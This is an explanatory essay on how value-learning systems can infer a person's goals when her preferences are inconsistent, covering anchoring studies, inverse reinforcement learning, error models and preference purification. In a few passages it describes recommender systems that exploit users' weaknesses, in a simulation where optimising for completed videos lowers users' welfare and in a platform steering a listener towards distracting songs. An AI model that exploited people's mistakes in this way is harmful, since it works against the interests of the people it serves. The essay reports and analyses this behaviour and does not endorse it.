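# Reasonable choice as a target for value learning when a person's preferences are inconsistent

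## What goes wrong when a person's preferences do not fit together?

Value learning is an approach to building AI systems in which the system infers what to pursue from evidence about people, instead of following a goal that its designers wrote down. The person the system acts for is its principal. An assistant that does a household's weekly shopping, for example, might use evidence such as its principal's past orders, the things she sends back, and what she says she likes. The target is separate from this evidence and is what the system uses the evidence to get right. Two designers could give the assistant the same five years of receipts, but one could ask it to predict the next order and the other could ask it to find the food its principal would be glad to have bought. The designers could not tell from the receipts which target was better.

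Whatever the principal prefers is an obvious target for the system, and it works well as long as her preferences fit together. When they conflict, there may be no particular thing she prefers, and the designer needs a different target.

### Preferences and utility functions

In economics and philosophy, a preference is a comparison made by a particular agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* gives its form as "Agent A prefers X to Y". This differs from the claim that X is better than Y, which could be true regardless of what anyone thought. The usual notation is X ≻ Y for "prefers X to Y", X ∼ Y for indifference, and X ≽ Y for "ranks X at least as high as Y", which covers both preference and indifference.

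Economists usually assume that preferences have two properties:

- Completeness: for any two options X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X (or both, if the person is indifferent). The person has a view on every pair.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.

Completeness and transitivity together place all the options in a single order, with ties allowed. A utility function u assigns each option a number so that X ≻ Y exactly when u(X) > u(Y). The numbers represent only this order, but they are convenient for a machine because they turn "do what the person prefers" into "pick the option with the highest number". A preference relation has a utility function only if it is complete and transitive.

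The economist Robert Sugden has a small example of what happens otherwise. Sugden (2005), in *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously*, imagines a man called Tom who would take an apple over an orange, an orange over a pear, and a pear over an apple:

apple ≻ orange ≻ pear ≻ apple

If Tom had a utility function, u(apple) would have to be greater than u(orange), u(orange) greater than u(pear), and u(pear) greater than u(apple). Then u(apple) would have to be greater than itself, which is impossible. A system could watch Tom choose fruit for years and not find his utility function, because he doesn't have one. Tom also has no best option, because whichever fruit an assistant hands him from a bowl containing all three, he prefers one of the others.

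Describing the options more finely removes the contradiction if "an apple when the alternative is an orange" and "an apple when the alternative is a pear" count as different things. Sugden finds this unpersuasive unless someone can explain why, from Tom's point of view, the value of an apple depends on what lies next to it. It also helps the assistant little, because the bowl with three fruits is a new situation and the finer descriptions don't rank its options.

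The most famous argument that cyclic preferences are irrational is the money pump. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. Starting with A, she pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now has her original stamp and 30 cents less, and the dealer can start again. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the argument assumes that each swap stays worth some payment to her no matter how much she has already paid, which is open to dispute. A designer doesn't need to settle that dispute, because real people may have cyclic preferences whether or not they should, and the system has to do something when they do.

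### Kinds of inconsistency

Preferences can fail to fit together in other ways too, and a remedy for one kind may do nothing for another.

What people say they want (their stated preferences) can conflict with the ranking an observer would infer from their behaviour (their revealed preferences). For example, a man says he wants to stop reading the news in bed, but most nights he reads it until one in the morning. Each set of preferences could be fully consistent on its own.

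Preferences can also depend on framing, which is how the options are presented. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) describes a study with two political candidates. One would bring 1,000 jobs to the district, and the other would bring 5,000 but had a drink-driving conviction. When people judged the candidates separately, they rated the first higher, presumably because a number of jobs is hard to assess without a comparison. When people saw the two side by side, they preferred the second.

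A person's preferences can also change over time. In another of Sugden's examples, Jane strongly prefers pasta to chicken for her evening meal when someone asks her at 10:00, and strongly prefers chicken at 10:30. An assistant that has to buy the ingredients at 11:00 needs to know which preference to act on, or whether to expect another change, even if one could say that her ranking is coherent at each moment.

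Finally, a person may be undecided. Sugden describes passing a cabinet of chilled sweet drinks in a shop on a hot day. He is thirsty but normally dislikes sweet drinks, and neither consideration feels stronger. If he were indifferent, as he would be between two identical cans, a penny off one option would settle the choice. Here it would not, so his preferences are incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates gaps that more knowledge or reflection would fill in exactly one way, gaps that could be filled in several ways, and gaps that nothing would fill. Its example of the last is a person who cannot say whether she would rather lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda. A value-learning system has a hidden ranking to discover only when the gap can be filled in exactly one way.

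One purchase can involve several of these at once. Sugden buys the drink, then supposes he would not have bought it if the shop had put the cans on a lower shelf.

### How common is this?

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment in which Ariely and colleagues paid 90 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to listen to an unpleasant noise. After hearing a sample through headphones, each student turned the first three digits of their social security number into a sum of money (678 became $6.78) and said whether, hypothetically, they would hear the noise again for that sum. The students then named the smallest payment they would accept for 100, 300 and 600 seconds of noise, and a computer drew a random price for each length. Students who had asked for less than the computer's price heard the noise and received that price, while those who had asked for more heard nothing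 and earned nothing. Under these rules, students did best by naming their true minimum.

The students knew what the noise was like and where the first sum had come from. Even so, those with social security numbers above the median asked for $5.76 on average, about 60 per cent more than the $3.55 asked for by those below it.

The answers were otherwise sensible. Both groups asked for more money for longer noises, and when the students ranked the noise against other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk, their numbers did not affect where they placed it. They seem to have known how bad the noise was but not how many dollars avoiding it was worth, and to have kept their later answers consistent with their first. Students who began with the shortest noise later asked $5.56 for the 300-second one, while those who began with the longest asked $3.65 for the same 300-second noise.

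This is awkward for value learning because no single record looks wrong. Sugden imagines two typical subjects, Alan and Betty, who ask for $3.55 and $5.76 respectively. Neither answer is unreasonable. A system that observed only Alan would learn a consistent list of prices, with no sign that he would have given different ones if his social security number had been different.

The direction of the result is probably more secure than its size. Other economists reran a related experiment, with starting sums of 10 and 50 cents instead of social security numbers, and found a gap of about 29 per cent that was not statistically significant. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, argue that the rerun was too imprecise to tell a sizeable effect from none. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 measured effects, finds that arbitrary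 starting numbers have a large influence on judgements overall, but a smaller influence or none when the numbers are random or when people have incentives to answer well. The noise experiment had both features, so 60 per cent may well be too high. The record of one of the researchers, Ariely, is also a concern. Journals have retracted two other papers he coauthored, the second in September 2026 after analysts found signs of data tampering, as Retraction Watch reported in *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026). Neither retraction concerns the noise experiment.

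People can choose inconsistently even without any manipulation. When a person faces the same choice between two options twice within a few minutes, the chance that she chooses differently the second time is around 25 per cent. Sugden gives this figure in a summary of laboratory work, citing two studies from 1989 and 1994.

A reversal rate of 25 per cent could arise in at least two ways. The person might have a clear preference in every choice but act on it with some noise. If she picks her favoured option with probability p each time, independently, she reverses herself with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 25 per cent when p is about 0.85. Or she might have firm preferences in half of the choices and choose at random in the other half. A system could recover a preference in every choice in the first case, but in only half of them in the second.

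In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tested whether people are steadier when the subject is serious. They asked who should get a kidney when there are two patients and one organ, a question that interests AI developers. Each hypothetical patient had eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, life years to be gained and past violent crimes. Participants judged 60 pairs per session in up to five sessions over as much as two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people would not recognise them. Of the 1,410 participants, the analysis covers the 404 who passed the attention checks and finished at least three sessions.

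On average, participants departed from their own more frequent answer between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. They were steadiest when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less steady when the features pulled in different directions. These rates look lower than Sugden's 25 per cent, but the measures differ: the person with p = 0.85 departs from her usual answer only 15 per cent of the time. So it is not obvious that the moral stakes made people any more consistent. (The participants were laypeople making imaginary decisions, and more than 800 others passed the attention checks but did not finish three sessions, so doctors or more typical members of the public might behave differently.)

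The instability carried over into the AI models that the researchers trained on these answers. One common method gives each patient a score, a weighted sum of the features, and sets the log-odds of choosing patient A over patient B equal to the difference between their scores:

ln [P(choose A) / P(choose B)] = Σ β_F (A_F − B_F)

Here A_F and B_F are the two patients' values on feature F, and β_F is the weight the participant appears to give it. Scores always produce a complete and transitive ranking, whatever the person's preferences are. If a system fitted a separate score for each fruit to Tom's three choices, all three scores would be equal, and the system would treat him as indifferent even though he has a definite preference in every pair. In the kidney study, individually trained models of a related kind had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable participants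 than for the most stable.

Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people may have been tired, or may have worked out what mattered to them. An AI system should ignore the change in the first case and follow their later answers in the second. The choices alone do not show which explanation is right. The researchers ask whether a system should align with the earlier preference, the later one, an average, or something else.

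### The proposal

The system could instead aim at what the person would reasonably choose. Her statements, purchases and answers on different days would all be evidence about that choice, but none would automatically be the target. This sounds sensible, but two parts of it are undefined.

The word "would" refers to a hypothetical situation, and the proposal does not specify which one. For a participant in the kidney study, it could mean what she would choose after a fresh reading of all eight features, after 300 comparisons, or after a month of thought. It could also mean what she would choose with better information or without errors of reasoning. There may be no single choice she would make, only a range of rankings that she might have had.

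We need a standard for what counts as choosing "reasonably". Sugden thinks that preferences like Alan's and Betty's are "arational" rather than irrational, because there is no single price that a rational person must put on listening to a noise. If any rationally permissible choice is reasonable, then $3.55 and $5.76 both qualify, and the target for Alan is a range of prices. A stricter standard could narrow the range, but anyone who proposes one would have to say where it comes from, because Alan's own preferences do not supply it.

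## Can a person's choices show what they really want?

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for working out a person's goals from her behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and an algorithm looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe the largest published application they know of, which used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills and scenery. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

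These methods need an error model, which is an assumption about how a person's choices depart from what she wants. The simplest error model says that they never do. Another common one, Boltzmann rationality, says that she chooses better options more often but sometimes slips at random:

P(choose a) ∝ exp(β Q(a))

Here Q(a) is the total reward she can expect if she takes action a and chooses well afterwards, and β measures how reliable she is. When β is 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she almost always takes the best option. With two options, this becomes the log-odds formula from the kidney study, with the difference in Q multiplied by β. The kidney study's formula therefore already contained an error model.

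Random slips cannot explain every kind of mistake. Suppose the man who says he wants to stop reading the news in bed reads it on 25 nights out of 30. The log-odds are ln(25/5), or about 1.6, so with β = 1 the system would infer that reading gives him 1.6 more units of reward than sleeping. It could hardly infer that he prefers sleep, because random slips do not make the worse of two options the more frequent one in the long run. Assuming that his mistakes are random therefore rules out, before anyone looks at his behaviour, the possibility that he really wants to stop and usually fails.

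### One choice, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a system could learn if it made no assumption about how rational the person is. They describe a person with two components. Her reward function R represents what she wants. Her planner p represents everything that turns this into action, including her biases, forgetfulness and limited foresight. Together they produce her policy π, which is what she would do in every situation:

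p(R) = π

The system observes π and has to infer both p and R from it, which is a little like finding two numbers from their sum. The example of the man with the news shows how badly this can go. He can read or sleep, and he reads.

| Planner | Reward for reading | Reward for sleeping | How the planner chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the higher reward | He reads |
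| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lower reward | He reads |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Takes reading, whatever the rewards are | He reads |

An assistant that controlled his phone would need to know which row was right. If he is rational, it should find him more news. If he is anti-rational, it should switch the phone off at eleven. If he is indifferent, nothing it does matters to him.

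Watching him for another year would not help, because all three rows predict that he will keep reading. Watching his other choices would not help either. Suppose that at lunchtime he pays for an app that locks his phone at night. An anti-rational planner with a reversed reward would also buy the app, so the purchase alone does not show that he wants to sleep, though most people would take it as a sign that he does. To treat the purchase as better evidence than the reading, a designer has to assume that he chooses more sensibly at lunchtime than at midnight.

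Armstrong and Mindermann prove the general version, even for a system that knows the person's entire policy. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the observed policy. A system that cannot rule out any reward function also cannot limit the damage it might do. Whatever it does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible shortfall.

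Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward leaves behaviour unchanged, for example, but this is harmless because it also leaves the ranking of options unchanged. Other ambiguities disappear if the system can watch a rational person in enough different environments. When the person's rationality is itself unknown, the rewards that fit their behaviour can rank options differently, and watching them in more environments does not settle which ranking is right.

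### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

The anti-rational man looks contrived. Many theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually deal with this by preferring simple ones, so a system could perhaps do the same. Armstrong and Mindermann tested the idea with Kolmogorov complexity, which measures how simple something is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument has four steps:

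1. Running a planner on a reward function produces the policy. A program for any pair that fits is therefore almost a program for the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A few extra lines of code turn the policy into each kind of pair in the table. For the rational one, give a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, and add a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. These pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair can be.
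3. A pair that people would find reasonable has to contain more information than the policy, because it also says how far each choice falls short of what the person wanted. It would have to specify, for example, how strongly an arbitrary number sways this person when she prices chocolate, and how strongly when she prices wine. This makes it longer, so a preference for simplicity counts against it.
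4. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function costs almost nothing. Even if the system somehow found the reasonable pair, the pair with the opposite reward would be about equally simple.

The third step is the least secure, and Armstrong and Mindermann offer its conclusion as a conjecture. They support it by noting that judgements of rationality differ between cultures and between people, and even change when the same person hears an argument. The measure also depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the reasonable pair had a one-character name. But the fourth step needs only a language in which minus signs are short to write, and it is enough to defeat the proposal, because an assistant cannot use a rule that fails to distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

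People still judge each other's wants and mistakes constantly, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone cannot supply these beliefs. One example, from Gorman and Armstrong's *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022), is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Other assumptions concern a person's meta-preferences, meaning her preferences about which of her own preferences should prevail. Gorman and Armstrong point out that programmers may add such assumptions without noticing when they correct "obvious" errors or label data in a way that seems natural to them.

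### Inferring preferences from someone who makes mistakes

If a system needs assumptions about mistakes, researchers can write them down and see how well they work. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) did this for false beliefs and temptation in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*.

They model temptation as hyperbolic discounting, in which a person multiplies a reward that is d days away by 1/(1 + kd). With k = 1, $100 today is worth 100 to her and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so she takes the $100. If both payments are 30 days further off, the $100 is worth 3.23 and the $110 is worth 3.44, so she plans to wait for the larger sum, but when the thirtieth day comes she changes her mind and takes the $100.

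People can differ in whether they expect their own preferences to change. Evans and colleagues imagine two agents looking for somewhere to eat. Alice takes the shortest path towards a vegetarian café, which leads past a doughnut shop, and ends up eating doughnuts. She is "naive" because she did not expect her preference to change when she got close. Beth has similar preferences but is "sophisticated". She expects that she would give in near the shop, so she takes a longer route that avoids it.

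To explain such a walk, the system considers many possible agents, each with its own utilities for the restaurants, beliefs about which are open, strength of discounting and amount of random noise. It calculates how likely each agent would be to take the observed path and uses Bayes' rule to find the most probable explanations. For Alice's walk, the system infers either that her choices are very noisy or that she is naive and values the café somewhat more than the doughnut shop. If she valued the café much more, she would have resisted the doughnuts.

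In one case, the same agent takes three walks, eating doughnuts twice and reaching the café once, by the long route. A method that allowed only for random noise would infer a preference for doughnuts. The model of Evans and colleagues gives a 59 per cent probability that the agent prefers the café, because someone who simply likes doughnuts would have little reason to take the detour. The researchers showed the same walks to 50 people, and 27 of them (54 per cent) said the agent preferred the café. That is too close to an even split to show what most people would say, but it suggests that many people consider more than how often someone chooses a thing.

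In another experiment, 120 people who had already seen the agent go to the café twice rated several explanations of a new walk. They rated temptation highest, with the agent giving in to it on Alice's route and avoiding it on Beth's. People who hadn't seen the earlier visits more often suggested that the agent preferred one doughnut shop to another, or hadn't known which places were open. The model's three leading explanations were the same as theirs.

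So it is possible to infer what a biased person wants, but the results depend partly on the researchers' assumptions. They included no anti-rational agents, which ruled out the reversed reward. They also judged the system by whether its inferences matched those of ordinary people, so if people misjudge what someone wants, a system that passes this test will make the same mistake. They name finding another standard as a priority for future work.

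A less obvious assumption is that the person's real preference is the one she would have without discounting. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, have an example that shows what is at stake. Buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising has −16, and the benefits that follow have +30. A person who divides each reward by one plus its delay values the whole plan at

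−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

Going home is worth 0, so she buys the membership. Once she has it, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and she goes home. Without discounting, exercising is clearly better than going home. But Skalse and Abate note that when preferences change over time like this, there is no unambiguous sense in which one policy is better than another. She could follow the plan she made at the start or the preference she has at the gym door, and the arithmetic is correct for both. They also prove that even unlimited data on such a person's behaviour generally does not reveal enough about her rewards to identify her optimal policy.

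Prediction can help designers tell which error model is right. Many methods assume that people plan over an unlimited future. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) instead model people as looking a limited number of steps ahead, with the number depending on the situation. They tested this on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. The share of actions predicted correctly rose from 54.9 to 64.7 per cent on the road and from 62.9 to 71.8 per cent on the highway. This is good evidence about how far ahead people look, but not evidence against reversed rewards, because changing the sign of both the planner and the reward would leave every prediction the same. The inferred rewards were also consistent with those from the standard method, so most of the improvement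 seems to come from a better account of how people plan.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that very mild mistakes in the error model can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. The output may not look wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that when the assumed model of decisions is false, the system still arrives at a well-defined reward function, but it may not be the person's own.

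### When the person is still finding out

Sometimes a person chooses badly because she does not yet know what she likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers a film viewer who explores genres while a system tries to infer her tastes from what she watches. The paper proves what the system can and cannot learn under two assumptions about her.

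One assumption is that she has no regret in the long run. Her regret is the total reward she would have had from always picking the best option, minus the total she actually had. "No regret" means that this gap, averaged over all her choices so far, shrinks to zero. The system can then find her best option simply by predicting that she likes whatever she chose last. But no method is guaranteed to recover the rest of her preferences. If she watches a thriller every night, she may love thrillers and dislike everything else, or she may like all genres equally. She has no regret in either case. The system can keep recommending thrillers, but if they run out, it has no basis for choosing what to offer next.

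The other assumption is that she makes random mistakes that follow the Boltzmann model, while her estimates of her own rewards become more accurate. Her less frequent choices now also reveal something about her rewards. If she settles into watching thrillers 60 per cent of the time, comedies 30 per cent and documentaries 10 per cent, her reward for thrillers exceeds her reward for comedies by ln(60/30)/β, or about 0.69/β. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a system using these frequencies can recover all the rewards (apart from a constant added to every one), with an average error that shrinks over time if she learns fast enough and tries every option. A similar guarantee about matching her choice probabilities is still a conjecture.

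This improves on treating her early choices as settled preferences, but the result depends on β. If β is 2 instead of 1, the gap between thrillers and comedies halves. A negative β would reverse the ranking, as it does for the anti-rational man, so the proof assumes that β isn't negative. The researchers also assume that she is getting closer to a fixed true reward, which would not fit the kidney study's participants if they were just getting tired. Someone like Alan, whose price for listening to a noise depended on an arbitrary number, might settle on $3.55. The system would then recover that price very accurately, even though it was no truer than $5.76.

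### Stating and showing

An assistant can also ask people what they want instead of relying only on their behaviour. Ellis and Huang (2026) compared choices with written instructions as sources of evidence in *Should I State or Should I Show?*. They had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries, write instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices on their behalf, and then make 13 new choices themselves. For each person, one copy of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 received the first 13 choices and another received the written instructions.

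The copy with the past choices correctly predicted 74 per cent of the new ones, and the copy with the written instructions predicted 71 per cent. With no information about the person, the model predicted 65 per cent, so the past choices added only 9 percentage points and the instructions only 6. Two past choices were enough to match the accuracy of the written instructions, as long as those choices were not easy ones.

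The problem with the instructions seems to have been how people wrote them. When Claude instead wrote a description of each person's preferences from their 13 choices, predictions based on that description were right 73 per cent of the time, so a written description could convey most of the information. People were also poor judges of which source represented them better. Excluding ties, 56 per cent handed their decisions to the more accurate agent, which is not significantly better than chance.

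Ellis and Huang scored both agents against later choices, so this result doesn't show that revealed preferences capture what people really want. Three-quarters of their subjects showed at least one pattern of choices that expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, does not allow. For example, someone might prefer a certain prize to an 80 per cent chance of a larger one, yet prefer a 20 per cent chance of the larger prize to a 25 per cent chance of the smaller one. According to the theory, dividing both chances by four should not change her preference. If she had written "always follow expected utility" and then chosen inconsistently again, Ellis and Huang would have counted her instruction as the failure. They may have been right, but she might also have looked at her choices and wished she had followed the instruction.

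Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when their statements and choices diverge, for instance because of temptation. Noise makes the comparison harder. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) treats people's choices and the values they put on things as two noisy measures of one underlying preference. If the noise differs between the two measures, they can disagree even though the preference has not changed. Working out which measure is closer to that preference again requires an assumption about errors.

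Supplying both kinds of evidence does not avoid the question of which to follow. Ellis and Huang gave models both the choices and the written instructions, and looked at cases where the two pointed to different lotteries. Claude followed the instructions 67 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 49 per cent. In such cases some people will not get what they want, and who loses out at present depends partly on which company's model they use.

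### Choosing in order to steer

People who know that a system is learning from them may change what they do. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a listener who wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Her deliberate side ("system 2") decides whether to accept a recommendation, and her impulsive side ("system 1") then decides how long she keeps listening. The platform tries to maximise listening time, so it has an incentive to play the singer.

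She can teach the platform to play calm music by turning the singer down, but this costs her something, because she does enjoy the songs. Suppose calm music is worth 10 to her per recommendation and the singer is worth 8. Turning down the singer loses her 8 now and gains her 2 on each later recommendation. When other users' habits push the platform strongly enough towards the singer, she will do this only if the number of recommendations she effectively takes into account, counting the current one, is greater than

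10 / (10 − 8) = 5

If the singer were worth 9, the number would be 10. A listener with less foresight gives in, and the platform's operators get what they want from her.

Shirali also considers a button that signals disinterest and takes a little effort to press. If she listens to the singer for twice as long as to calm music, and pressing the button reduces her reward by 1, the threshold in this example falls from 5 to 3.5. The result is theoretical, and it assumes that listeners know their own rewards and that the platform knows their strategies. Still, it gives designers a practical reason to offer people an easy way to signal disinterest.

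It also shows why choices can be misleading evidence. When the listener turns down a song, she may be trying to influence what the platform plays over the next hour. A system that inferred she disliked the singer would be wrong, since she might want to hear exactly those songs that evening. Shirali can say that the platform is failing her only because his model assumes that her deliberate side has her true interests and her impulsive side does not, which listening data alone would not establish.

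### Predicting a choice and justifying it

A reward function can be used to predict or imitate what a person does, or to justify acting on her behalf. Skalse and Abate observe in their work on discounting that a reward function used for prediction or imitation need not match her actual preferences, as long as it helps with that task. But if it is used to justify acting on her behalf, it must be right about what she wants.

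Gorman and Armstrong simulated how far people's choices can differ from what they want. Their recommender picks one of 1,000 videos each day, and the chance that a user watches to the end depends on how well the video fits both her preferences and her weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers. When a system was given both and used them to maximise completed videos, users finished about 77 per cent of its picks. Their average reward was about −2.4, on a scale where zero is what they would have got from doing something else. When a system chose the video each user would actually prefer, users finished only 46 per cent, but their average reward was about +3. The exact numbers depend on formulas that Gorman and Armstrong made up for the simulation, but the results show that an accurate model of someone's mistakes is just as useful for exploiting them as for correcting them.

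To correct mistakes, the system has to know which choices are mistakes, so its error model has to judge choices as well as describe them. When Evans and colleagues infer that Alice prefers the café, they treat the preference she had when she set out as her real one and her choice outside the doughnut shop as a mistake. Another designer could treat the choice at the doughnut shop as her real preference and her original plan as over-ambitious, and still predict exactly the same walks.

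One might object that mistakes are psychological facts, and that behaviour is just a poor way to find them. This objection has some merit. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who calls a bet. She may want the money and think she has the winning hand, or she may want to flatter her opponent and infer from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her action is the same in both cases, but someone who could inspect the process behind it might be able to tell which it was. Some mistakes are also uncontroversial. We don't need a theory of the good life to say that a man who walks to a noodle shop because he wrongly believes it is open has made a mistake by his own standards.

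Temptation is a harder case. Even if a brain scan showed that one process makes Alice head for the café and another makes her stop for doughnuts, it would not show which process should decide what she eats. Justifying an answer requires reasons, and a ranking of options does not contain any. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that preference models in general cannot easily represent reasons, such as valuing honesty because it makes trust possible or looking after one's health to be there for one's children. If Alice chose the café because her doctor warned her about sugar, that is a reason to discount the doughnuts, but if she only wanted to impress a colleague, it is less clear that stopping for doughnuts was the mistake.

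An error model therefore includes a view of what choosing well means. Economists have to state that view openly when they use preference purification, the attempt to recover the preferences a person would have acted on without errors of reasoning.

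## Could the target be what the person would choose without mistakes?

The choice a person would make without mistakes is hypothetical, so a designer has to say how the imagined chooser differs from the real one. In preference purification, the imagined chooser is the same person without her errors of reasoning. Idealised choice instead uses as its target what she would choose if she had more information, experience or time to reflect. The two approaches overlap, because not knowing something can count as an error, but they have different problems.

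### Subtracting errors

Purification is easy when everyone agrees what the mistake is. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) gives the example of energy companies that sell the same product at different tariffs, which are so complicated that customers often fail to choose the cheapest. Few would dispute that this is a mistake, because people would rather pay less for the same amount of the same product. An assistant that moved its principal to the cheapest tariff would be giving her what she already wanted.

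Anyone can rank the tariffs by price without asking the customer, but most choices have no such ranking. In a 1990 experiment, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and two colleagues gave some students a coffee mug and asked at what price they would sell it back. They offered other students a choice between a mug and various sums of money. Students in both groups would go home with either a mug or some money, but the median value of the mug was $7.12 for the sellers and $3.12 for the choosers. Being told that you already own a mug doesn't make it worth twice as much, so the two figures can't both be right. But the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

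In another experiment, workers chose free snacks for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were probably hungrier, than if they chose after lunch. The time of the choice should make no difference to what they eat next week, but a designer who wants to remove its effect still has to decide whether to trust the late-afternoon choice or the after-lunch one.

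Economists have suggested several ways to remove the effects of mistakes from choices like these. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel would discard the choices a person made when something impaired her attention or judgement, and keep only the preferences that do not vary with irrelevant circumstances. This is cautious, but it gives no ranking where the remaining choices still conflict. Han Bleichrodt and two colleagues consider a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, using the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. They would fit a model of the patient's choices that includes two common biases, distorting probabilities and feeling losses more than gains. They would then remove both biases from the model and use the rest to pick the treatment. This always produces a consistent ranking, but it is less clear that the ranking is the patient's own.

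### Is there a rational chooser inside?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler, who popularised the idea of "nudging" people towards better choices, say that people often make decisions they would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues apply this idea to an imaginary cafeteria customer called Joe, who takes either cream cake or fruit, whichever is more prominent on the counter. The manager wants to arrange the food so that Joe gets what he really prefers, so she needs to know what he would take if his reasoning were perfect.

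Infante and colleagues call this improved Joe "SuperReasoner". He has Joe's tastes and feelings but none of his limitations. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But there may be no correct formula for weighing health against enjoyment. He still feels Joe's inclination towards whatever is at the front of the counter, and if his reasons don't settle the matter, he can act on that inclination without breaking any rule of good reasoning. So SuperReasoner might make the same choice as Joe.

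The manager wants to know what Joe prefers, and she would learn very little about that by insisting that a truly rational person would always have a preference that ignored the display. SuperReasoner, an imaginary person, could satisfy that rule by making up a preference, for instance by deciding always to take the cake.

According to Infante and colleagues, purification works only if there is an "inner rational agent", a part of the person that already has complete and consistent preferences but sits inside a psychological shell that gives it poor information and carries out its decisions badly. They see no psychological basis for such an agent. Some psychologists divide thinking into a fast, automatic system and a slow, reflective one, but there is no particular reason to expect even the reflective system to have a complete ranking of cakes and fruit. It probably evolved later than the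 automatic system and seems mainly to help it with difficult problems.

It can also be hard to tell whether a person has corrected an error or just made a decision. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of expected utility theory, once found that his own preferences broke its rules. He preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. To see what had gone wrong, he pictured each gamble as a draw from 100 numbered lottery tickets:

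| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Gambles 1 and 2 pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do Gambles 3 and 4, so Savage ignored those tickets. Both decisions then become the same choice, between a certain $500,000 and a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. He found that he would take the certain sum, and concluded that his preference for Gamble 4 had been an error. Infante and colleagues don't object to this, but they point out that he had added a new choice to the two he already had, and used it to overrule one of them because he felt surer about it. Someone else could accept the same theory, reflect just as carefully, and change their mind about Gamble 1 instead.

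Infante and colleagues accept that professionals sometimes need to make a person's preferences consistent, which they call regularisation. An economist whose model gives everyone one home has to pick an address for people who have two, and a doctor who needs consistent preferences can similarly construct them from a patient's answers. The doctor can defend the result as practical, but not as what the patient secretly wanted. An assistant may likewise have to choose either cake or fruit for Joe, but its designers should then admit that they made the choice.

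### Consistency without an inner agent

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defends purification, agrees that there is no inner rational agent but denies that purification needs one. He describes a woman who cares about her health but sometimes goes on sugar binges and immediately regrets them. It seems clear that she would skip the binges if she were fully rational. We can tell this from her concern for her health, her regret and the harm the binges do her, without supposing that an inner rational agent preferred healthy food all along.

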